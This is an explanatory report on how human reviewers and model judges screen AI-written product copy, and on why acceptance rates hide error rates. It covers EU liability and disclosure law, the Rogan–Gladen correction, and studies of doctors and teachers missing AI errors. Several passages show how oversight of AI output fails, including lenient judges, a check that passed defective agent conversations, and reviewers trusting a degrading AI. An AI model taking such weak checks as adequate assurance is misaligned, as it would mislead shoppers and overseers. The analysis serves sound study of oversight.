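A lightly edited draft may have had a serious fault, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of the fault. A seller who corrects a kettle's capacity from 2.7 litres to 1.7 changes only one character, and the platform records an acceptance. Another seller might make a larger edit by replacing "boils in no time" with "boils fast", yet leave the false claim about the double wall in place. To learn about faults from sellers' edits, the platform would have to record what they changed and whether it was a fact or a matter of taste.

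### Who answers for the text

The platforms' terms make sellers responsible for the AI-generated content they use. Under Amazon's guide, sellers who use this content agree that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate, complete and lawful. A seller who approves a thousand listings without reading them has still agreed to this, so the agreement is not evidence that the review took place.

Michelle_Amazon's guide puts the same wording beside the 14-day rule. Suppose Amazon's AI adds the double wall to the kettle's description while the brand owner is on holiday, and the change goes live. The guide doesn't specify whether leaving the text up counts as "using" it, but it makes sellers responsible for any changes needed to describe their products accurately, whether or not they have seen the text. One seller replied that this puts sellers at fault for errors that Amazon introduced.

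eBay also holds sellers responsible for a listing's accuracy whether they or its AI wrote it, according to Morton. In her test of the mousepad that eBay's tool took for a ceramic plaque, a second attempt identified it as a refrigerator magnet. A seller who corrected only the title would still have been answerable for the wrong category, item details and description. Morton argues that eBay should bear the consequences when its own software creates the error. That seems fairest for changes the seller never requested. She describes tests in which eBay put AI-generated pictures of fashion models into sellers' listings, and in one reported case the picture altered the garment's sleeves and collar. Sellers had no way to refuse.

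A platform's terms govern matters between the platform and the seller, while buyers and regulators rely on consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from giving consumers false information about a product's main characteristics if this is likely to affect their decision to buy. It makes no exception for text that an agency, a supplier or a program wrote.

Good faith may not be a defence either. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian travel agency whose brochure wrongly promised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had assured the agency that the promise was true, but the court held that a claim can be misleading whether or not the business took proper care. A kettle seller who trusted a plausible draft would, if anything, have a weaker excuse. But the directive covers businesses selling to consumers, so it usually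 won't apply to someone selling their old clothes on eBay.

### Whether shops must disclose AI-written descriptions

eBay said to Digital Commerce 360 in 2023 that it didn't tell shoppers which descriptions AI had written, since the seller edits and approves each listing. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose certain AI-generated text, but it similarly exempts text that has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The exemption also requires a person or company to hold editorial responsibility for publishing the text.

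The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to interpret it, but they are not legally binding (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*).

Ordinary product copy very probably falls outside the duty to disclose. The article covers only text published to inform the public about "matters of public interest". According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the subjects that the guidelines count as public interest include politics, justice, public health and consumer safety. A kettle description that mentions automatic shut-off touches on safety, but its purpose is to sell the kettle. A shop could be less sure that the duty doesn't apply if a model wrote its recall notices or an article on which cots are safe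 for newborns.

According to Stephenson Harwood, the exemption for text of that kind requires substantive human review and is lost if AI materially changes the text after a person has signed off. A click alone is therefore not enough, and fourteen days of silence could hardly count as substantive review. An AI rewrite of text that the seller had already approved would also put the exemption at risk.

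The same article has a separate rule for deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated pictures, sound or video that people could mistake for authentic. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, cites the guidelines' example of an advertiser who would have to disclose an AI-generated picture because it could mislead people about a product's appearance or use. A picture of a real product on an AI-generated background needs no disclosure as long as it doesn't mislead. If eBay showed shoppers in the EU a picture like the one in its test, with altered sleeves and collar, it would look much closer to the first case.

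Product text may also carry a mark that shoppers never see, because Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. The requirement covers text on any subject. The European Commission's guidelines exempt minor corrections of grammar and style, but not rewriting that changes the meaning. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

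Marking or labelling a false description as AI-generated does not make it lawful. The Commission's guidelines state that labelling should not affect whether content is illegal under other laws. A seller who discloses that AI wrote "double-walled" could still be liable if that description is false and a customer burns a hand.

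## Calculating the error rate behind an acceptance rate

JD.com's reviewers accepted 80% of the drafts they saw on an average day. The number of errors they let through depends on how many of those drafts were faulty and how well the reviewers could tell faulty drafts from sound ones. One published case, from Amazon, has enough figures to work through this kind of calculation.

### The two formulas

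Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 kettle descriptions, of which 300 are faulty. They reject 150 of the faulty descriptions and accept the other 150. They also accept 650 of the 700 sound descriptions and wrongly reject the other 50. Their acceptance rate is 80% (800 of 1,000), and 18.75% of the descriptions they accept (150 of 800) are faulty.

The general version needs four more quantities. The fault rate (f) is the share of drafts sent to the reviewers that are faulty, here 30%. The catch rate (c) is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewers reject, here 50%. The sound-pass rate (s) is the share of sound drafts that the reviewers accept, here 650 out of 700, or 92.9%. The published error rate (e) is the share of accepted texts that are faulty.

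Every accepted draft is either a faulty one that the reviewers missed or a sound one that they passed. The missed ones make up f(1 − c) of all the drafts and the sound ones (1 − f)s, so the acceptance rate is

A = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)s

and the published error rate is the faulty part of that total:

e = f(1 − c) / A

Epidemiologists have long used the same formulas for medical tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. A rejected draft corresponds to a positive test, c to the test's sensitivity and s to its specificity. A faulty draft that goes live corresponds to a sick patient who tests negative.

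### Four ways to reach 80%

A shop that knows only A has one equation with three unknowns, and a great many combinations of f, c and s satisfy it. Four of them, each for 1,000 drafts:

| Reviewers | f | c | s | Faulty texts among the 800 accepted | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Lenient: miss half the faults, reject few sound drafts | 30% | 50% | 92.9% | 150 | 18.75% |
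| Fussy: miss half the faults, reject many sound drafts | 2% | 50% | 80.6% | 10 | 1.25% |
| Random: reject one draft in five unread | 20% | 20% | 80% | 160 | 20% |

The shop with the fussy reviewers has an excellent model. Only 20 of its 1,000 drafts are faulty. The reviewers reject 200 drafts, of which 190 are sound and ten are faulty. A manager who responded to the 80% acceptance rate by ordering work on the model would miss the main problem, which is that the reviewers reject too many sound drafts.

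At the shop with random reviewers, 20% of published descriptions are faulty, the same share as with no screening, and 200 products have no description. Because these reviewers don't read the drafts, the acceptance rate would stay at 80% even if every draft were faulty. Screening lowers the error rate only when reviewers reject a larger share of the faulty drafts than of the sound ones, that is, when c > 1 − s.

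As with Tuesday's 900 kitchen drafts, the acceptance rate A and the fault rate f together don't determine the error rate e. If f is 20% and A is 80%, e can be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion about people who check language models' answers. If each answer gets one verdict and nobody knows how reliable the checkers are, the true accuracy is in general "not point identified", meaning that several values fit the data equally well. They propose getting repeated verdicts on the same answer or having an expert rule on it, both of which cost money.

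Two of the four situations are unlikely, because JD.com's reviewers presumably didn't reject drafts at random and no reviewer is perfect. Lenient and fussy reviewers are both plausible, and a shop with one kind publishes 15 times as many errors as a shop with the other.

### Amazon's 150,000 advertisements

Liu and colleagues' system at Amazon wrote search advertisements for 10,000 search terms, with 12 headlines and three descriptions per term. Reviewers read all the texts for a term and accepted or rejected each one using the marketing team's guidelines.

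They accepted 97.21% of the 150,000 texts. The team checked a random sample of these verdicts by hand and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. None of the acceptance rates from JD.com, eBay or Amazon's tools for sellers came with a check like this.

The 3% is the published error rate. The other quantities take a few lines of arithmetic that the paper doesn't include, so what follows is a calculation from its figures and not one of its findings. Applying the two mistake rates to all 150,000 texts gives these counts:

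| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4,374 | 2,971 | 7,345 |
| Sound | 141,441 | 1,214 | 142,655 |
| Total | 145,815 | 4,185 | 150,000 |

About 4.9% of the drafts were faulty (7,345 out of 150,000). The reviewers caught 2,971 of those, about 40%, and accepted about 99.1% of the sound drafts. Screening therefore cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3%. The reviewers read about 50 drafts for every faulty one they removed.

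### What the team concluded

Liu and colleagues take the 97% acceptance rate as a sign of high-quality generation, and the calculation mostly supports them. About 95% of the drafts were sound, which is still a good result.

The paper describes the reviewers' overall error rate of 3.71% as "confirming the trustworthiness of human evaluations", which is harder to accept because a reviewer who approved every advertisement without reading it would have had an error rate of only 4.9%, the share that were faulty. Careful reading of 150,000 texts therefore lowered the error rate by little more than one percentage point. The overall rate is the average of the two mistake rates, weighted by the numbers of acceptances and rejections.

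Choi and colleagues warn of the same problem with model judges, which are language models that accept, reject or score another model's output. When most of the output is correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate. In their tests on exam questions, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time.

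The team also wanted a set of labelled advertisements for testing automatic checks. With an overall error rate of 3.71%, the set is useful for that, although 29% of the "reject" labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues also report that reviewers found no safety problems or toxic language. The low catch rate weakens this finding less than it might seem. If the queue had contained ten offensive texts and reviewers had a 40% chance of noticing each one, they would have missed all ten less than 1% of the time. Reviewers probably notice insults more readily than irrelevant text, so the real chance of missing all ten would be even lower. Reviewers could easily have missed a single offensive text, but it is very unlikely that there were dozens and they missed them all.

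### How firm the 40% is

The team reports the 3% and the 29% as whole numbers. A mistake rate from 2.5% to 3.5% would appear as 3%, so from rounding alone, the catch rate could be between about 37% and 45%. The team gives the combined rate, 3.71%, to two decimal places. If it calculated that rate from unrounded figures, the catch rate was close to 40%.

The missing sample size matters more. If the second check covered 200 acceptances, 3% would be six mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. The catch rate could then be anywhere from 24% to 60%, even if the 29% were exact. A check of 2,000 acceptances would narrow that range to between 35% and 47%.

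The calculation also assumes that the second check is correct, but second checks can also be wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations between customers and an AI agent that takes food orders. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. They disagreed about eight, and in seven of those, one person had missed a real defect.

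*One note in three* (2026) audited software that writes up medical consultations. A physician judged nine suspected errors that a panel had already dismissed, without being told which items these were, and considered all nine genuine. The audit had deliberately picked them from dismissed cases that the panel rated as prominent, so they weren't typical, but the result still reflects poorly on the panel.

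If Amazon's checkers found only half of the faults in the accepted texts, the true published error rate would be 6% and the catch rate about 25%. If they were instead too strict, and wrongly marked one sound text in every hundred as faulty, about a third of the acceptances they counted as mistakes were correct, and the catch rate would rise to about 50%. The reviewers probably missed more than half of the faults, but the figures are too uncertain for a much more precise estimate.

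### Working back from the rate

A shop that has measured c and s separately, for instance by putting known errors in the queue, can use them to estimate the fault rate from A. Rearranging the formula for the acceptance rate gives

f = (s − A) / (c + s − 1)

This is a form of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With Amazon's figures, the top of the fraction is 0.9915 − 0.9721, or 0.0194, and the bottom is 0.4045 + 0.9915 − 1, or 0.3960. The result is 4.9%, as before. The match only confirms the arithmetic, because c and s came from the same table as the 4.9%.

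The correction needs c + s to exceed 1. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula divides by zero when the sum is exactly 1. The random reviewers, with a catch rate of 20% and a sound-pass rate of 80%, are an example. They reject faulty and sound drafts equally often, so A is the same whatever the fault rate. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure only counts as a test if it does better than this. The formula still works when the sum is below 1, but reviewers would then be accepting faulty drafts more often than sound ones, and correcting that would be more urgent than estimating f.

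When the sum exceeds 1, A should lie between 1 − c and s. If it falls outside that range, the shop can tell that something is wrong with its measurements. For example, if Amazon had tested its reviewers and concluded that they accepted 95% of sound drafts, an acceptance rate of 97.21% would have produced a negative fault rate. That would have meant either that chance had distorted the result or that the test drafts were unlike the ones in the daily queue.

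### The correction in AI evaluation

Researchers have recently begun to apply the correction to model judges. In this case, A is the share of answers that the judge marks as correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this raw share is too high when the answers are mostly bad and too low when they are mostly good. The point where it switches from too high to too low depends on the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the switch comes at a true accuracy of 75%. Amazon's reviewers passed most of the faulty drafts and hardly ever rejected a sound one, which puts their switch at about 98.6%. The share of sound drafts was below that, so their acceptance rate made the drafts look better than they were. The fussy reviewers accepted 80% of drafts when 98% were sound, so their rate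 made the drafts look worse.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviews as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs that people had already labelled, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The study used these two rates to correct its counts across 65,704 pairs. When GPT-5.4 classified fewer than 3.2% of a group as similar, the study set the corrected figure to zero, because false positives alone could have produced that many.

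The correction doesn't necessarily save work, since people have to label examples to find c and s. Choi and colleagues compared it with the simpler approach of having people check a random sample of the answers directly. On one set of exam questions, calibrating the judge would have needed fewer human labels in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even on favourable assumptions. On a second set, with questions that included pictures, it would not have needed fewer labels for any pairing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction with newer methods, some of which give more precise estimates from the same labels.

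### When the correction misleads

Dividing by c + s − 1 magnifies any error in the measurements. With Amazon's figures the divisor is about 0.4, so if the true sound-pass rate were one percentage point lower than 99.1%, the estimated fault rate would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%.

Edwards and colleagues' own example has this problem. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been close to zero or nearly 10%. Much of the uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

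The estimate can also go wrong when c and s are measured on one set of texts and used for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, c + s − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler reused error rates from one model's answers to compare both models, a corrected comparison confidently favoured the worse model.

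In an earlier round of Amazon's advertising project, before the team improved the way the system looked up products, reviewers rejected 15% of the texts in a test on 3,000 search terms, so A was 85%. If the catch rate and sound-pass rate were the same as in the later round, 36% of the drafts would have been faulty, as would 25% of the accepted ones.

That is probably far too pessimistic. The early system wrote about ice hockey for people shopping for drinking cups, and reviewers who knew the cups would have spotted that more easily than an ordinary exaggeration. If they caught 90% of the faults in that round and accepted sound drafts at the later rate, the fault rate would have been 16% and the published error rate only 1.9%. The accepted advertisements would then have contained a smaller share of errors in the earlier round than in the later one, even though the acceptance rate rose from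 85% to 97%. The paper reports no check of the reviewers' verdicts in the first round, so it's impossible to tell whether this happened.

No correction can help when the check never rejects anything. An automatic check on the food-ordering agent that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 defects. With A at 100%, the formula gives a fault rate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. The same happens when a human reviewer clicks "accept" on everything. The agent's check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A separate model judge often wrote notes about problems with orders, but nobody had connected those notes to the check.

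### A dull phrase and a wrong allergen statement

All of these formulas count a faulty draft as one fault, however much harm it could do. "A chocolate bar for lovers of chocolate bars", which is a fault under most style guides, counts the same as "Dairy-free" on a bar that contains milk.

Suppose two food shops each produce 10,000 drafts, of which 490 are faulty. Of these, 480 contain dull phrases and ten contain false dairy-free claims. Both teams of reviewers reject 198 faulty drafts and treat the sound drafts identically. The first team catches 198 dull phrases and none of the false claims, while the second catches 188 dull phrases and all ten false claims. Both shops have the same A, f, c, s and e, and each publishes 292 faulty texts, but only the first publishes false dairy-free claims, which could lead people with milk allergies to eat chocolate containing milk.

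The US FDA's guide *Food Allergies* explains that allergic reactions range from hives to fatal breathing problems and shock. The FDA has received many reports of undeclared milk in dark chocolate, and milk causes more recalls than any other undeclared allergen. Undeclared allergens were the leading cause of food recalls in 2023, according to the University of Georgia's Cooperative Extension. These recalls concern packaging, whereas a buyer misled by a web page may still read the correct label when the bar arrives. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, which is one reason EU law requires allergen information to be available before an online purchase.

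Fault labels can hide severity even when a system records more than "accept" or "reject". In one of Zhang, Wang and Lei's cases, a customer remembered a dairy allergy mid-order and asked to confirm the order anyway. The safe response was to check the basket for dairy first. The agent's model judge could score only three things, none of them safety, and it filed this type of case under "brand voice", along with problems of tone.

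Translators have weighted errors by severity. *Preliminary Stage* describes one scheme for scoring translations, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which by default multiplies a minor error by 1, a major one by 5 and a severe one by 25. The European Parliament's scale, in the Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), uses 50, 150 and 1,500.

If dull phrases count as minor errors and false dairy-free claims belong in the top category, the careless shop's published texts score 532 penalty points on the first scale, and the other shop's score 292. On the Parliament's scale, the scores are 29,100 and 14,600. The manager would see from either scale that something was wrong, but not from e.

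The weights still count one false allergen claim as equal to 25 or 30 dull phrases, so a shop could offset the claim in its score by fixing that many phrases. Such weights may be reasonable for a translation that somebody will correct before use, but they make little sense when the error could kill a customer.

*One note in three* separates the judgment of whether an error is genuine from the later judgment of how severe it is. A food shop could do the same and calculate f, c and e for allergen claims alone, but it would need a lot of data. If the careless shop's 9,721 accepted texts contained ten false claims, a random check of 500 texts would more likely than not miss all ten.

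## What reviewers judge and how often they miss errors

Reviewers reject drafts for the reasons a platform gives them. If the review form has no place for a type of fault, most drafts with that fault will count as accepted, however carefully reviewers read them. Reviewers also miss many faults that the form covers, and experiments in medicine, teaching and baggage screening help explain why.

### The reasons on Amazon's form

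Reviewers of Amazon's 150,000 search advertisements chose their reasons for rejection from a fixed list, and Liu and colleagues report how often they used each reason in their 4,185 or so rejections:

| Reason | What it covers | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | Text with little or no connection to the search term | 48.64% |
| Too specific | Text about one feature or product when the search was broader | 22.49% |
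| Over claim | Exaggeration beyond what is reasonable or substantiated | 13.92% |
| Mention sales | Any reference to sales, discounts or promotions | 7.11% |
| Bias | Text that leaves out shoppers by age, gender or the like | 5.96% |
| Too creative | Text so abstract that it may confuse | 1.74% |
| Others | Vague, unclear or incomplete text | 0.14% |
| Hate speech | Offensive language about a group | None |

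These shares are approximate, because the team's second check found that 29% of the rejections were mistakes, and the paper doesn't break those mistakes down by reason. Still, about seven in ten rejections were for text that missed the search term or fitted it too narrowly.

No reason on the list covers factual errors. "Over claim" comes closest, and reviewers used it for about four in every thousand advertisements. It would cover an advertisement that overstates the size of a power bank's battery, but not one that understates it. Elsewhere the paper mentions "misleading claim" as a possible reason, but neither the list of definitions nor the screenshot of the reviewing software includes it. A reviewer who noticed a wrong fact could have chosen "others", but reviewers used that reason only about six times.

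The "too specific" rule probably reduces factual errors by removing many of the claims that could be wrong. An advertisement for "electric kettles" leads to a page with dozens of kettles, so a headline that gives a capacity is out of place even if the number is right. Headlines that pass are more like "Power Up With Athletic AG1", from the screenshot, which contains nothing to look up. Amazon's 97% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how a product description full of measurements would do.

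In the first round of the project, which covered about 3,000 search terms, the form also had a middle option. Reviewers marked 65% as "accept", 19% as "accept but mixed" and 15% as "reject". Liu and colleagues don't define "mixed", but it may mean that some of the texts for a search term were good and others weren't. If "accept but mixed" had counted as a rejection, the acceptance rate for that round would have been 65% instead of 85%.

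Reviewers seem to have used the middle option mostly for exaggeration, which appears under "mixed" for 7% and under "reject" for only 2%. For irrelevant text the figures are 3% and 10%. The paper's commentary gives the 7% as a rejection figure, but its table lists it under "mixed". If a form offers only "accept" and "reject", reviewers who are unsure about an exaggerated claim have to pick one, and the acceptance rate depends on which they pick.

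Liu and colleagues also treat the absence of safety problems as evidence that their system is trustworthy. They define safety as avoiding harmful or offensive language and following advertising standards, and the closest reason on the form is hate speech. An advertisement that calls milk chocolate "dairy-free" makes a false claim but contains no hate speech. The finding therefore has almost no bearing on whether shoppers can rely on the advertisements' claims.

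### Claims that reading can't settle

One description in the screenshot reads, "Athletic Greens packs essential vitamins and minerals for energy and health." Anyone can see that the sentence is fluent and suits the search term, the product's name. A reviewer could confirm the vitamins from the label. Clinical trials would be needed to show whether the powder gives people more energy, and a reviewer is unlikely to find that evidence through the product link beside the text.

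Claims in product copy differ greatly in what it takes to check them:

| Claim | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| "A kettle for your kettle needs" | The text alone |
| "Now 30% off", where the platform bans price claims | The text and the list of banned phrases |
| "5,000 mAh battery" | The product record |
| "Double-walled body" | The product itself, or the maker's drawings |
| "Safe for newborns" | Safety tests |
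| "Relieves back pain" | Medical trials |
| "Half the carbon footprint" | A study of the supply chain, and an answer to "half of what?" |

A reviewer with 30 seconds can judge the first two rows and, if the record is on the same screen, probably the third. Judging the others requires evidence that an ordinary reviewer has neither the time nor the means to find. If the form offers only "accept" and "reject", the reviewer has to guess, and a guess in favour of the draft counts the same in the acceptance rate as a verified claim.

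Bans on particular words partly solve this. Amazon bans "anti-bacterial" in bullet points, so a program can check for the word without anyone having to test whether the product kills bacteria. But the program would not catch "keeps germs away", so a reviewer would have to recognise it as the same claim. A shop could also send every health, safety or environmental claim to someone who can ask the supplier for evidence, and count those drafts separately until the supplier answers.

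Missing information is even harder to judge by reading. A toy's description can omit the choking warning without containing a false sentence. The review *For the record*, which covers speech software for clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. A list of required statements for each product type would help more than closer reading.

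### How often people accept human copy

People reject human writing too, so an acceptance rate below 100% doesn't mean a machine wrote badly. In *Attract me to Buy*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) tested this on 200 samples from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Six people decided whether each text could serve as the product's description. Three were annotators who had helped prepare the study's data, a job the team gave to professional copywriters. According to a table caption in the paper, the other three were frequent online shoppers, but the main text seems to describe them as advertising slogan designers.

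| Who wrote the text | Passed by the three annotators | Passed by the three shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants' copywriters | 74%, 77%, 79% | 90%, 81%, 89% |
| The team's own model | 42%, 44%, 43% | 50%, 56%, 53% |
| CPM, a general Chinese language model | 30%, 23%, 27% | 40%, 47%, 39% |

Today's models write far better than either of these, so the lower two rows are mainly of historical interest. The top row remains more relevant because it shows that professional judges rejected about a quarter of the copy that merchants had paid people to write. By that standard JD.com's 80% looks close to human quality, but the comparison is loose because JD.com's reviewers had different instructions and may have been more or less demanding. A shop could find its own baseline by adding some human copy to the queue without telling the reviewers which texts were written by people.

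In all three rows, every shopper passed more texts than any annotator, though with only 200 texts, the differences within each group could be chance. The shoppers' average pass rate was ten percentage points higher for both the human copy and the team's own model. If a shop moved half its queue from judges like the annotators to judges like the shoppers, its acceptance rate would rise by about five points with no change in the drafts.

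Two reviewers with similar acceptance rates may also object to different texts. One annotator passed 148 of the 200 human texts and another passed 154, but the table doesn't show how many texts both passed. That number could be anywhere from 102 to 148, so a shop that published only what both accepted would have an acceptance rate between 51% and 74%. If the reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault, the fault rate also depends on whose judgment the shop adopts.

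To check the rules they used to select their data, Zhang, Hou and colleagues had several testers each apply them to 100 random examples. Most testers passed about 60%, and the team concluded that "random subjective factors hardly have any influence". But two people who each pass 60 of the same 100 texts could disagree about 80 of them. The similar totals are evidence that the testers were about equally strict, but they don't show that the testers agreed on which texts to pass.

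### Experiments with known errors

Amazon's reviewers caught about 40% of the faulty advertisements. Doctors did no better in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

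Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Another summary, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. About 22% of the replies were faulty before the doctors read them, and about 15% were still faulty afterwards. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

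Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Sellers who polish the wording of a listing may also leave errors in.

Product reviewers usually know less about kettles than doctors know about medicine, and they have less reason to worry about the consequences. But the patients were imaginary, which may have made the doctors less careful, and the results are based on only four errors. The misspelt medicine is the most like a fault in product copy, because it resembles a wrong model number. Spotting the diabetic emergency took clinical reasoning, which is little like anything needed to check a product description.

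Doctors may also behave differently at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world trials, clinicians seldom used the AI drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Human review can work well, too. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, so reviewers had good reason to expect them, and a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas a sentence that wrongly calls a kettle "double-walled" still makes sense.

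Reviewers can also fail to notice when a good system becomes unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers described the AI as 96% accurate, but it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

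The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, although the unaided judgments of those who first assessed the recordings without the AI stayed about as accurate throughout. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. The physicians lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI. A reviewer who has accepted 97 of the last 100 drafts is in a similar position and may reasonably suspect that their objection to the next one is wrong, although judging heart sounds is very different from reviewing product copy and few models become this unreliable.

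Reviewers' judgments can also depend on whether they are told that work came from a person or an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the score. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair score by counting. It was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

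When teachers saw a score that was too low, their own marks ended up further from the fair score if they thought that score came from an AI. The average gap was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human one, and the researchers estimated the effect at 0.3 points, or 22%, using a regression. When the score was too high, the label made no clear difference. Scores that are too harsh or too lenient are hard to compare to faults in product text. The more useful result for a shop may be that even with the human label, teachers were 1.39 points off on average, while copying the wrong score would have left them three points off.

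### When faults become rare

A better model makes fewer errors, which can make reviewers worse at finding those that remain. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in simulated baggage. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts have the same difficulty in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's usual workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later judged all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session.

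One type of fault can be extremely rare even when faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Ten false dairy-free claims in 10,000 drafts would be a rate of 0.1%. If reviewers behave like these players, their average catch rate will overstate their chance of noticing these false claims, which are the faults that matter most.

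When faults are rare, people can also start to see faults that aren't there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had people classify dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, they came to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they came to see innocuous ones as unethical. Warning people about the effect didn't prevent it, nor did paying them to resist it. A copy reviewer who hardly ever sees an outrageous claim might start to reject "boils fast" as an exaggeration.

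Missing rare faults raises the acceptance rate, and widening the idea of a fault lowers it. Suppose a new model cuts a shop's fault rate from 20% to 5%:

| | f | c | s | Acceptance rate | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 60% | 95% | 84% | 9.5% |
| After, reviewers unchanged | 5% | 60% | 95% | 92% | 2.2% |
| After, reviewers miss more faults | 5% | 44% | 98% | 96% | 2.9% |
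| After, reviewers object to more | 5% | 76% | 88% | 85% | 1.4% |

In the last row, the share of faulty drafts fell by three-quarters, but the acceptance rate rose by only one point. That row also has the lowest error rate of the four rows, but a manager comparing acceptance rates would prefer the reviewers in the row above.

Which effect is stronger seems to depend a good deal on feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this shift was larger if they were told after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that no target was present, so people come to expect none.

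In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they received feedback, they flagged fewer lesions if targets were rare, but without feedback this effect disappeared and may even have reversed slightly. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, they too became more reluctant to flag rare targets only when they received feedback.

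Most people who screen product copy probably never learn whether a draft they accepted was wrong. Without that feedback, they should be less likely to become lenient over time, and more likely to start counting more things as faults where the boundary is vague, as it is with exaggeration. Finding a wrong number in a paragraph is more like visual search, where some of the tendency to miss rare targets persists without feedback. The same team could therefore reject fair praise and overlook false capacity figures. None of these experiments used product text, so a shop would have to test this prediction.

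### Skill and strictness

Two teams with the same catch rate may need different help, because one may fail to recognise faults that the other recognises but lets pass. Signal detection theory separates these problems, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each draft and rejects the draft if that suspicion passes a threshold. Skill is how much more suspicious the reviewer is of faulty drafts than of sound ones, and strictness is how low the reviewer sets the threshold.

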